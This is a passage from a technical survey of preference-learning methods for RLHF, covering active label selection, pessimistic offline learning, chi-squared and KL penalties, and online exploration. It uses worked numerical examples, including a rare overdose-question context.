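Suppose two contexts have no features in common, with a reward difference of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A G-optimal design would split the labels evenly, while Zhao and Jun's plan would give about 99% to the second context because it needs about a hundred times as many as the first.

The learner doesn't know θ, so the main algorithm works in rounds. After a warm-up that covers all directions, it drops every comparison whose fitted reward difference exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold, and divides the next labels among the remaining comparisons. When none remain, it collects a second set of labels for the same list of comparisons it had labeled and fits the final model only to that set. This roughly doubles the number of labels, but the confidence bound is valid only if the comparisons are chosen without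 using the labels that the model is fitted to.

The method has a guaranteed limit on how many labels it needs, and that limit is lower when most comparisons are easy. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, the limit's leading term is at most the fewest labels any method needs times a factor that depends on the largest reward difference. This factor is about 19 when the difference is 5.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule. It puts a confidence interval around each fitted reward difference and labels the comparison whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. That amount, the remaining doubt, is the half-width of the interval minus the absolute fitted difference. In the following invented pool, the half-width is twice the uncertainty width:

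| Comparison | Fitted reward difference | Uncertainty width | Interval | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 to 4.8 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.9 to 1.9 | 0.9 |

APO would select A for labeling because it is the widest. A rule that selects the closest contest would choose B, and the greedy rule chooses C.

Skipping A is safe only if its interval contains the true difference. In the original two-feature example, the fitted difference for the rare context was −6.9 after 100 common labels, with a width of 0.87, but the true difference was +6.9. If the half-width were again twice the width, the interval would run from about −8.6 to −5.2 and exclude the true value. The greedy rule would then choose any comparison whose interval contained zero over the rare one, and a few close comparisons could use up the whole budget. APO does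 not use the fitted difference, so it would avoid this mistake. The warm-up in Zhao and Jun's main algorithm also protects against it, but the greedy rule has no warm-up.

### Where the features come from

All of these methods except the language-model version of AE-Borda assume a feature map fixed in advance, and a bad map can make active selection worse than random sampling. Suppose the map in the two-feature example leaves out urgency. The feature difference is then 1 for common contexts and −1/2 for the rare one. After any number of labels, the rare context has half the width of a common one, so APO would never select it. Random sampling would reach it once in a thousand draws, and a developer who trains the whole network could use that label to learn the missing feature.

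To avoid assuming a linear reward model, Das and colleagues prove a second bound for general classes of preference functions, which depends on two measures of the class's complexity. For the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, this bound is looser than their first by a factor of √κ.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps APO's rule for contexts but takes the features from a neural network. The features of each response are the gradient of the network's output, which lists how much the output would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. For a linear model θ·φ, the gradient with respect to θ is φ, so the rule includes APO's as a special case.

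They report that the worst-context gap shrinks as √(d̃/T), where d̃ is an effective number of dimensions, and describe this as improving on APO's rate by a factor of about √d̃. The improvement is doubtful because their proof bounds the widths through the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. If the labelled vectors have length at most 1 in d dimensions, that eigenvalue is at most 1/d, which puts back a factor of √d that the stated rate treats as a constant. If the labels miss some direction, the eigenvalue is zero. The proof therefore requires labels that cover every direction, which active selection is meant to provide.

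Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, take the gradients from the language model they are training. Since they use DPO, the model is its own reward model. In each round, the method

1. draws 1,000 prompts from the dataset and has the current model write three responses to each, which gives 3,000 comparisons;
2. picks the comparison with the largest uncertainty width, where z is the gradient of one response's reward minus that of the other;
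3. adds this z to V at once and repeats the second step until it has 50 comparisons;
4. obtains the labels and trains the model on them with DPO.

Updating V immediately after each selection removes the problem with rewordings, because selecting one rewording reduces the width of the others before the batch is complete.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and randomly project them onto 8,192 dimensions. They also rescale every gradient to length 1, because its size depends on how long the text is. They write in one passage that longer texts produce smaller gradients and in another that they produce larger ones, but rescaling removes the dependence either way.

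The method recomputes its features in every round, so what it selects depends on what the model has already learned. To test whether this matters, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-2B, a small open model, on separate sets of examples, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the second version its best win rate and the first version its worst. With a fixed feature map, the method would have selected the same labels for both versions.

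ActiveDPO has weaker theoretical support than APO. Its error bound applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and the paper acknowledges that one step has not been proved for transformers, the architecture of current language models. The proof also uses a limit in which the gradients hardly change during training, so the bound describes a model with nearly fixed features. However, ActiveDPO uses the model's own gradients because the model's features do change.

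Drawing 1,000 candidates at random can still miss rare prompts. A prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the dataset is among the candidates in only about 10% of rounds. Drawing 50 prompts at random and labelling all of them would include it in 0.5% of rounds. Screening therefore makes the prompt about twenty times as likely to be labelled, provided the rule selects it when it appears.

### Uncertain contexts that nobody needs

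A large width means that a comparison differs from everything labelled so far. This can be true of overdose questions, but also of truncated prompts, encoding errors and strings of random characters.

Suppose the pool of 1,000 contains 900 common contexts that share one feature, plus the overdose question and 99 corrupted prompts, each with a feature of its own. With λ = 1, APO labels one common context, which reduces the squared width of all 900 to 0.5. The other 100 contexts still have a width of 1, so APO uses the next 99 labels on them, and nearly all the money goes to labeling corrupted prompts. Worse, the policy in the 900 common contexts now depends on a single label, and with 73% agreement it is wrong in all of them 27% of the time. Random sampling would have used about 90 of the 100 labels on the common contexts and got them right.

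This is partly because APO's guarantee is meant to cover the worst context in the pool, and a corrupted prompt counts as a context. A developer who cares about some contexts more than others can multiply the widths by weights, or delete corrupted prompts before computing the widths. Either way, the developer has to judge which strange prompts matter, because the widths don't measure that.

Zhao and Jun's rules can also waste labels in a related way. People shown two equally meaningless responses will choose at random, so the true reward difference is close to zero and collecting more labels never establishes which is better. The theory assumes there are no exact ties, but resolving a difference of 0.01 still takes on the order of 10,000 labels and brings almost no benefit.

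### Contexts that are not in the pool

No selection rule can pick a context that the pool doesn't contain. The cheapest remedy is a larger pool, since unlabelled prompts cost far less than labels. If a kind of question makes up 1 in 10,000 of all prompts, a random pool of 100,000 prompts has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing no such question. A larger pool doesn't help with situations that haven't arisen yet, such as questions about a drug that comes onto the market next year.

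Some contexts are sampled so rarely that a developer has to construct them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this for agents that act in simulated environments. Its method, ReQueST, first learns a generative model of how situations begin and develop. It then searches for hypothetical sequences of behaviour that would be informative to label. A user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of neural networks learns to predict these marks. Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could in principle replace the marks.

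The trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people to a track with one, illustrates the idea. Suppose that in every common situation, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A consequentialist and a deontologist then always agree, so no number of labels on common situations can distinguish their reward functions. ReQueST would construct the missing case, with more people on the current track but some on the other. The two-feature example has the same structure.

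ReQueST looks for four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

- behaviour on which the networks in the ensemble disagree;
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may turn out to be bad;
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, so that the data include enough unsafe cases;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

APO's widths correspond most closely to the first and last. The second finds a different kind of error, in which the reward model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. A policy that maximises predicted reward is likely to end up where these errors occur.

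Left to itself, such a search would produce nonsense, so each candidate τ has to score well on

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures one of the four aims, p is the probability of the behaviour under the generative model, and λ now sets the price of being unrealistic. With λ = 0, the user may not understand the cases at all. With a very large λ, the search returns only ordinary situations.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. Baselines adapted from earlier methods did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well people can judge constructed cases.

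For preference training, a pretrained language model could supply both the prompts and the probability p. The probability term also penalises rare contexts, but the penalty is small. A question 1,000 times less likely than a common one loses log 1,000, or about 7 units of log-probability. A string of 100 random letters has a log-probability of about −326, while ordinary English text of the same length is around −70 at one bit per letter. A suitable λ could therefore exclude gibberish without penalising overdose questions much. When selecting from a pool, the same term would filter out most of the corrupted prompts.

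Searching with a prompt generator would not filter out fluent prompts that no user would write, and it relies on the generator to produce the right cases. Reddy and colleagues trained their generator on random behaviour that explored a wide variety of states. A prompt generator trained only on early testers' questions could give questions about a new drug such a low probability that the search would never return them.

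## The case for caution with the data one already has

Choosing which contexts to label helps only developers who can still collect labels, and many have only a fixed set of comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes this setting, offline learning, as one where the analyst receives a fixed log and cannot change the assignments that produced it. Advocates of caution argue that such a log can be enough, because the learner doesn't need accurate rewards for every response as long as it avoids relying on rewards that the labels don't support. Theorists call this approach pessimism. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

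### How a policy finds the errors in its reward model

Suppose a context has 101 possible responses. Response A has a true reward of 1 and many labels, so its fitted reward has a standard error of 0.1. The other 100 each have a true reward of 0 and few labels, so their fitted rewards each have a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the reward model is right on average about every response. But the highest of the other 100 fitted rewards is about 2.5 on average, so a greedy policy almost always picks one of those responses and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

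Maximising a fitted reward selects whichever response the model overrates most, and the largest overratings occur where labels are scarce. This is usually called over-optimisation. As training proceeds, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the data or the algorithm causes this. No algorithm can help if the labels lack the necessary information, but in the example they contain it. When three standard errors are subtracted from each fitted reward, A scores about 0.7 and the best of the others typically scores about −0.5. The policy now picks A about 99% of the time, with the same labels as before.

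Zhu and colleagues prove a similar contrast on the four-response problem. The greedy policy's gap stays at 0.1 or more however many labels it has, while a pessimistic policy's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Their method, for linear rewards, has five steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every weight vector within a distance B of θ̂, measured in the norm defined by V. With B set from the bound on the estimation error, this set contains the true weights with high probability.
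3. For each policy π, average the features of its responses over contexts and subtract a fixed reference vector v. Call the result z_π.
4. Score the policy by the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set gives it, which works out as θ̂·z_π − B × width(z_π).
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The method subtracts the reference vector v because labels contain information only about differences between rewards. In an example from the paper, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so every comparison between them has z = (0, 1). The labels contain no information about the first feature, and with v = 0 the penalty on either response could be arbitrarily large. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the first feature, which never affects the choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

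The guarantee takes three steps to prove. Measure all rewards relative to v, and suppose the true weights are in the set. The true reward of the returned policy is then at least its score, since the score is a worst case. Its score is at least that of any target policy π*, since the method picked the highest. And the target's score is at most 2B × width(z_π*) below its true reward, because no two weight vectors in the set are more than 2B apart. Therefore

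average gap to π* ≤ 2B × width(z_π*).

The greedy bound in the first section depends on the width of the comparison between the best response and the one the policy picked, which may be the least labelled. The cautious bound depends only on the target's width. In the example with 101 responses, it is 0.6, twice the margin of 0.3 subtracted from A. The standard errors of the other hundred responses don't affect it, although the margin has to widen slowly as more responses are added.

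Since B grows as √d and the width falls as 1/√T, the gap scales as √(d/T) times a factor that depends on how well the data cover the target. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with equally good coverage.

### Covering one good policy

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism to general classes of reward functions. The method keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a baseline policy across these functions.

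With general rewards there is no matrix V from which to calculate a width, so Zhan and colleagues define coverage by how badly a reward function can misjudge the target while still fitting the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates their concentrability coefficient for prompts and responses. Write Δ(a, b) for the true reward difference between two responses to the same context and Δ_r(a, b) for the difference according to a candidate reward function r. Then

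C(π) = max over r of E[Δ(a, b) − Δ_r(a, b)] / √(E_data[(Δ(a, b) − Δ_r(a, b))²]),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, contexts come from deployment, a from the target policy and b from the baseline, so it measures how much r undervalues the target. The denominator is the typical error of r on the labelled comparisons. If some r fits all of those exactly and still undervalues the target, C(π) is infinite.

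With T labels, the gap to any target policy is at most of the order of

κ · C(π) · √(log N / T),

where N measures the size of the class of reward functions and κ is the same constant as in the bound for Das and colleagues' algorithm, which contains only its square root. If the target is the baseline itself, C(π) is zero. The trained policy is then at least as good as the baseline, with high probability, so Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the policies that generated the data.

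A guarantee that depends on C(π) for the target policy alone is a single-policy guarantee. Non-pessimistic methods generally need all-policy coverage, which means C(π) must be small for every policy under consideration. Suppose the labelled responses are all sensible answers of varying quality. They cover a policy that gives the best of those answers, but not one that recites random words. A greedy learner is safe only if the data rule out a high reward for random words, whereas a pessimistic learner avoids them because the data don't support them.

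Covering even one policy can be hard when people compare whole conversations. Zhan and colleagues show that if the target policy is up to C times as likely as the data to take a given step, it can be up to C^H times as likely to produce a given sequence of H steps. With C = 2 and ten turns, that ratio can reach 1,024. They also prove that good coverage of individual steps is not enough. On some problems, every method falls short of the target policy by a constant amount no matter how many labels it has, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

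### Error bars depend on the labels

Pessimism protects the learner only if its error bars are wide enough, and whether they are depends on how people make mistakes. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this by comparing pairwise labels with ratings, in which people score each response on an absolute scale.

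For ratings, they analyse a standard pessimistic method that takes each response's mean rating, subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√m for a response with m ratings, and picks the response with the highest result. The method normally requires the data to cover only the best responses. In the problem they construct, the best responses are at least half as common in the data as under the best policy, which is good coverage by the standards of this literature. Even so, the expected reward gap between the method's choices and the best policy stays at a constant fraction of the reward range as the number of ratings grows.

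The penalty fails because it uses only the variance of the ratings. Ji and colleagues allow rating noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a poor response with few ratings can have a mean rating too high for the penalty to cancel. A learner that knew the full noise distribution could set a sufficient penalty, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic.

Bias in people's ratings slows learning. Suppose people report the square of the true reward, so that rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. Low rewards are then hard to tell apart, and the gap in reward between the learned policy and the best one shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of ratings. Halving that gap takes sixteen times as many ratings.

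A pairwise label can't take an extreme value, and the Bradley–Terry model fully specifies its noise. Under that model, Ji and colleagues adapt Zhu and colleagues' theorem and find that the gap shrinks as 1/√T even if the data covers only the best policy. But the constant includes a factor of about exp(R√(SA)) for S contexts with A responses each and rewards up to R. For 1,000 contexts with two responses each and R = 1, that factor is around 10^19.

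The advantage of comparisons also depends on the model. Ji and colleagues consider one context with two responses and let the same bias affect both kinds of label. Ratings then need fewer samples than comparisons if the noise in the ratings has a variance of at most 4, on a scale where expected ratings lie between 0 and 1. They conclude that comparisons work well in practice because people probably make them with less bias, but their theorems assume this lower bias and don't prove it. The assumption matters most in rare contexts, where there are too few labels to show that the learner's error bars are too narrow.

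### Cheaper versions for language models

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including the KL penalty that RLHF already uses, and say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such penalties. Huang and colleagues reply that the KL penalty is too weak.

Their argument turns on how fast each penalty grows. They measure coverage by

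C₁(π) = the average, over responses drawn from π, of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x),

which equals the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy up to scaling and a constant. Suppose the reference policy urges the user to call an ambulance in 3% of its answers, and a candidate policy does so in 90%. C₁ is 27 and the KL divergence is 2.8. If the reference did so in only 0.03% of its answers, the data would contain a hundredth as many examples, and C₁ would rise a hundredfold to 2,700. The KL divergence would only rise to 7.0.

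The KL penalty therefore allows much larger changes to the policy than the chi-squared penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the trained policy can multiply the probability of a response by up to about exp(R/τ) under the KL penalty, but only by up to roughly 1 + R/τ under the chi-squared penalty. With R = 5 and τ = 0.5, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. The lower limit protects against a response that the reward model overrates, but it also holds back one that deserves its high reward. If 0.03% of the reference policy's responses recommend calling an ambulance, a factor of 11 raises this to at most 0.33%.

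Huang and colleagues apply the idea without a separate reward model by changing the DPO formula. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips very large differences. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the reward can't be solved for in terms of the policy.

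With a well-chosen τ, the gap to any target policy is at most proportional to √(C₁/T), which is a single-policy guarantee. The best τ depends on true rewards and coverage that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose τ from data. A τ chosen without that knowledge gives a bound proportional to C₁/√T, which is about five times as large when C₁ is 27. The guarantee also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, they prove that coverage of a single policy is not enough for any method.

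Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a different penalty. They start from a game in which an adversary picks the reward function. The adversary tries to lower the policy's reward relative to a baseline, but pays a price for fitting the labels badly. Exchanging the order of the two players' choices and substituting DPO's formula for the reward turns the game into a single training objective:

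DPO loss + ητ × average of −log π(a|x), for responses a from the baseline,

where η sets the weight of the second term. That term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. The resulting method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), uses the preferred responses in the data as the baseline.

A three-response example from the paper shows what the extra term does. The true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label ranks a above b. DPO minimises its loss by never giving b, however the remaining probability is split between a and c. It can therefore settle on an even split, which has an expected reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. RPO is also trained to imitate a, so it always gives a and gets a reward of 1. But RPO follows the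 label even when the label favours the worse response. A labeller would prefer b to a 38% of the time, and RPO would then always give b, for a reward of 0.5.

Researchers disagree about whether RPO is pessimistic. Swapping the order of the two players' choices requires a condition that holds if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. Linear reward functions form such a class. Huang and colleagues say that large language models don't satisfy the corresponding condition on policies, and that without it the combination of DPO and imitation has no single-policy guarantee. Their objection leaves open whether imitation helps in practice.

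Liu, Lu and colleagues report that RPO outperformed DPO in their experiments. They used both methods to train two series of models with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the responses to 150 held-out prompts per series. RPO won 56% of comparisons with DPO in one series and 54% in the other. Each figure has a sampling error of around 4 percentage points, so neither result alone is strong evidence. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public benchmarks in both series, for instance 7.38 against 7.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results are all averages over prompts, so they are little evidence of how RPO performs on rare ones.

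### Coverage of contexts and of responses

The density ratio from the first section has two factors:

ρ(x)/q(x) × π(a|x)/μ(a|x),

where q is the sampling distribution of contexts and μ is the policy that generated the labelled responses. For overdose questions, the factors were 10 and 30. Pessimistic methods differ in whether they let the first factor vary.

| Work | Training and deployment contexts | Context factor in the guarantee |
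|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Same distribution | Always 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Same distribution | Always 1 |
| Zhan and colleagues | May differ | Part of C(π) |
| Ji and colleagues | May differ | Part of the coverage coefficient |
| Liu, Lu and colleagues | May differ | Part of C(π), or a separate multiplier |

If contexts have the same distribution in deployment as in the labels, the rarity of a context doesn't affect the coefficient. In the two-feature example, suppose 1 in 1,000 labels falls on the rare context, the baseline is a′ everywhere, and the target is a. With linear rewards, the square of Zhan and colleagues' coefficient is the sum, over the two kinds of context, of (share in deployment)²/(share of labels). This square is 1 when deployment matches the labels, and about 11 if the rare context makes up 10% of deployment. For a policy judged on the rare context alone,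 it is 1,000, and the number of labels needed grows by the same factor.

A coefficient of 1 is correct for the average gap, but a small coefficient does not show that the data cover everything users might ask.

Liu, Lu and colleagues give a separate result for new prompts, which multiplies the bound on the gap by the largest value of ρ(x)/q(x), so offsetting a ratio of 10 takes a hundred times as many labels. To check that the ratio was moderate for their benchmarks, they represented each prompt by 1,536 numbers, plotted the prompts along the two directions in which training prompts vary most, and found that the benchmark prompts fell in the same region as the training prompts. Such a plot can't rule out a large ratio, because a direction that few training prompts share adds little to the total variation and will rarely be among the top two.

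Zhan and colleagues bound one of their coefficients by the product of a context ratio and a response ratio, and remark that the learner can control which responses it collects but not which contexts. This holds for a developer who labels prompts as users send them. The methods in the previous section instead assume that the developer can choose prompts from a pool, which would give the developer control over the context ratio too.

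### The context nobody labelled

In the milder two-feature example, the better response is ahead by 1 in every context. When all 100 labels fall on common contexts, the fitted weights are about (1, 0), and B = 2 is enough for the set to contain the true weights. The reference policy always gives the less complete response, which is worse for ordinary questions but better for the overdose question, because there it urges the user to get help.

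A greedy policy switches in every context and, as before, loses 1 on the overdose question. A policy that applies pessimism to each context separately switches on ordinary questions, where the fitted gain is 1 and the penalty is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. On the overdose question, the fitted gain is 0.5 and the penalty is 2 × 0.87 = 1.74, so the policy correctly keeps the reference response.

If the reference policy instead answered the overdose question in full and didn't urge the user to get help, the fitted rewards would favour that answer, the penalty would count against the alternative, and the policy would keep losing 1. In an unlabelled context, caution preserves whatever the reference policy already does. It prevents the damage that training on common contexts would cause, but it provides no information about which response is better.

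Even this protection disappears if the penalty applies to the policy's average reward, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' method. With v set to the average features of the reference responses, a policy that switches only in the 999 common contexts scores 0.8002. A policy that also switches for the overdose question scores 0.8006, so the method chooses it. The extra switch adds 0.0005 to the average fitted reward and only about 0.0001 to the penalty, because a small component in an uncertain direction barely changes the width of an average. With B fixed, the method would need about half a million labels on common contexts before it kept the reference response to the overdose question, and by then random sampling would have drawn that question about 500 times.

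This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the average loss from the mistake is 0.001. A developer who cares about each context can apply the penalty to each one separately. The three-step proof still works and bounds the gap in each context by 2B times the width of the comparison between the best response and the reference response.

Penalties based on response probabilities don't depend on whether labels are missing. If the reference policy gives the two overdose responses equal probability, both count as well covered, even if no one has ever compared them. With τ = 1, a chi-squared penalty lets the probability of the better response fall from 50% to 44%, compared with 38% under the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1, the probability falls to zero under the chi-squared penalty. RPO's imitation term doesn't help in this context, because no one has preferred either response. But Liu, Lu and colleagues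 also allow the initial model's own responses as the baseline. A developer could generate those for unlabelled prompts, which would hold the policy near its starting point in rare contexts without new labels.

Some recent work questions whether the learner should plan for the worst case. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves, for offline reinforcement learning in general, that a Bayesian version of the concentrability coefficient is never larger than the worst-case version. A Bayesian learner averages over the models it considers plausible, so one extreme model matters less. In the two-feature example, averaging would remove the protection that worst-case planning provides. If the learner starts with no view on whether people value urgency, positive and negative weights on that feature cancel, and the average reward favours the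 more complete answer to the overdose question. A Bayesian learner avoids this mistake only if it believes, before seeing any labels, that people probably want to be told to get help.

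## The case for exploring responses and taking contexts as they come

A cautious policy stays close to what its data support, so without new labels it can't discover that an unlabelled response would be better. In online preference training, developers collect these labels on whatever prompts arrive, and the learner selects which responses to compare.

One argument for exploring responses but not contexts is that good responses are harder to find than prompts. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a model which keeps proposing new answers and learning from people's choices could improve beyond what its labellers can write, since they only have to recognise a good answer. But the model has to find those answers among an enormous number of possible token sequences, whereas users supply the prompts. Taking prompts from users also keeps the training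 data in proportion to what people ask. If overdose questions become ten times as common after release, so do the chances to label them, and questions about a new drug can be labelled as soon as people start asking them.

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates training, where only the final policy matters, from deployment, where users receive responses while the learner is still collecting labels. Every poor response counts in deployment, so theorists measure regret, the sum of the sub-optimality gaps over all rounds. With d features and T rounds, the paper's method has regret of order d√(κT). Dividing by T gives d√(κ/T), which has the same form as Das and colleagues' bound but limits the average gap over the prompts that arrived instead of the gap at the worst context.

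### One round of online training

Xie and colleagues describe the simplest version, Online DPO. Each round has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives.
2. The current policy writes two responses to it.
3. A person, or a stronger language model, picks the better one.
4. The learner adds this label to all the earlier ones and runs DPO on the whole set, which gives the policy for the next round.

Suppose the reference policy urges the user to call an ambulance in 3% of its answers to overdose questions. About 6% of answer pairs (2 × 0.03 × 0.97) then differ on this point, and only the labels on those pairs show whether people want the advice. If they do, the policy learns to give it more often. Once 30% of answers include it, 42% of pairs differ, so evidence accumulates faster as the policy improves.

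This process corrects the reward model's overestimates much better than its underestimates. If the reward model overrates a response, the policy gives that response often, people reject it and its fitted reward falls. But the policy rarely gives a response that the reward model underrates, so it gets few labels that could correct the mistake.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Generating responses during training helps even if nobody labels them. DPO on a fixed dataset needs broader coverage than reinforcement learning that fits a reward model to the same comparisons and uses it to score new responses.

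The proof in *The Importance of Online Data* uses a prompt with three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose the rewards implied by a DPO-trained policy are 0.1 too low for the first two responses. The difference between those rewards is still correct, so the policy fits the labels as well as the true rewards would. But in DPO's formula, lowering a response's implied reward by 0.1 multiplies its probability by exp(−0.1/τ). With τ = 0.1, the first two responses together have only 37% of the probability, and the third has the other 63%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, although DPO is supposed to penalise that divergence.

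A method that samples from its own policy would generate the third response and be penalised for it. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most the range of the fitted rewards divided by τ. If the fitted rewards are bounded, the data therefore need to cover only policies within that divergence of the reference.

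Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which the same paper proposes as a remedy, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44% to 51% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

These arguments all concern coverage of responses. The theory assumes that contexts have the same distribution in training and in use. When a new response is sampled in an unlabelled context, the reward model that scores it may still be wrong there.

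### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

Collecting new labels on a policy's own responses doesn't guarantee that the policy will find the best response. Xie and colleagues prove this for a problem with one context and two responses. For any sufficiently small τ, there is a reference policy with which Online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first ½·exp(1/(8τ)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds for τ = 0.02, 134,000 for τ = 0.01, and 36 billion for τ = 0.005.

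The number grows this fast because the KL penalty is small even for a large change in a small probability. Suppose τ = 0.01 and the reference policy gives a certain response once in 270,000 answers. Giving it every time would lower the penalised objective by 0.01 × log 270,000, or about 0.125. The change is worth making if the response is better by more than that, but a learner that samples from the reference policy would need about 270,000 answers to see it once.

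Their method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), makes two changes to Online DPO. It draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and it minimises

DPO loss + γ × sum of log π(b|x) over the reference responses b collected so far,

where γ sets the size of the bonus. The second term lowers the probability of responses the reference policy already gives. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses gain. If one of them is good, the policy has found an improvement, and if it is bad, the next labels on it will show that.

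Regularized preference optimization (RPO), described in the previous section, adds nearly the same term with the opposite sign, which pulls the policy towards baseline responses. The signs differ because RPO collects no more labels and so cannot correct a mistake about an unfamiliar response, whereas XPO can collect labels to check its estimates.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which is how well the best possible data distribution would cover all the policies under consideration. In the two-response problem, an even split between the responses covers every policy with a ratio of at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better response. The gap shrinks in proportion to √(coverability/T), without the factor of exp(1/τ), though it still grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The bonus makes the objective non-convex, which is the main practical difficulty, and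 Xie and colleagues expect the objective to become harder to optimise as τ shrinks.

### Buying only some of the labels

When prompts arrive in a stream, most are similar to earlier ones and need no label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* gives a rule for skipping them. For each prompt, its algorithm (APPO) draws one response at random and pairs it with the response that has the highest plausible reward, measured as the fitted reward difference between the two plus a multiple of the uncertainty width. APPO requests a label only if the uncertainty width for this pair exceeds a threshold.

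The threshold depends on Δ, the smallest non-zero sub-optimality gap of any response in any context. In a skipped round, the width is small enough that the chosen response's gap must be less than Δ. No response has a gap between zero and Δ, so the chosen response is optimal and the round adds no regret. All the regret comes from rounds with labels, and there are at most order d²/Δ² of these, however long the stream is. Total regret is of order d²/Δ.

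In the two-feature example, with a threshold of 0.2 and every comparison between the two different responses, a learner following the rule collects 24 labels on common contexts and then skips those contexts. When the rare context first arrives, its width is 0.87, so the learner labels it too, and continues until the rare context has 24 labels of its own, for a total of 48. Because the rare context makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, collecting its 24 labels takes about 24,000 rounds. Labelling everything that arrives would take 24,000 labels for the same result. The rule therefore removes nearly all of the extra labelling but none of the delay, while a learner that could pick the rare context from a pool would avoid both.

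The guarantee requires knowing Δ in advance, or searching for a suitable value. One nearly tied pair of responses also raises the bound on labels for the whole stream, even if the tie is in a context that hardly ever occurs. Lowering Δ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

The language-model version, ADPO, replaces the width with the size of the fitted reward difference. It requests a human label only when the difference is small, and otherwise trains on the label the model predicts. ADPO used 32,000 labels, compared with 62,000 for ordinary DPO, and had a slightly higher average score on public benchmarks. But the replacement is dangerous for rare contexts, for the same reason as in Zhao and Jun's greedy rule. In Das and colleagues' rare context, the fitted difference is −6.9. ADPO's threshold in the main experiment was 1.5, so it would train on the model's wrong prediction there,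 whereas APPO would request a human label. The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't cover ADPO.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) that a learner does not need exploration bonuses. Their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the reward model by maximum likelihood, and switches to the policy that maximises the fitted reward minus a KL penalty.

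The proof starts from the first section's formula for that policy,

π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) = exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the numerator lies between 1 and exp(R/τ). Z(x) is the average of the same quantity over the reference policy's responses, so it lies between the same limits. Therefore

exp(−R/τ) ≤ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ≤ exp(R/τ).

This holds for the best policy under any reward function in the range, including the true one. So if the optimal policy gives a response with probability p, the reference policy gives it with probability at least p·exp(−R/τ). Since every pair contains a reference response, the data will eventually cover every response the optimal policy might give, without the learner having to search for them.

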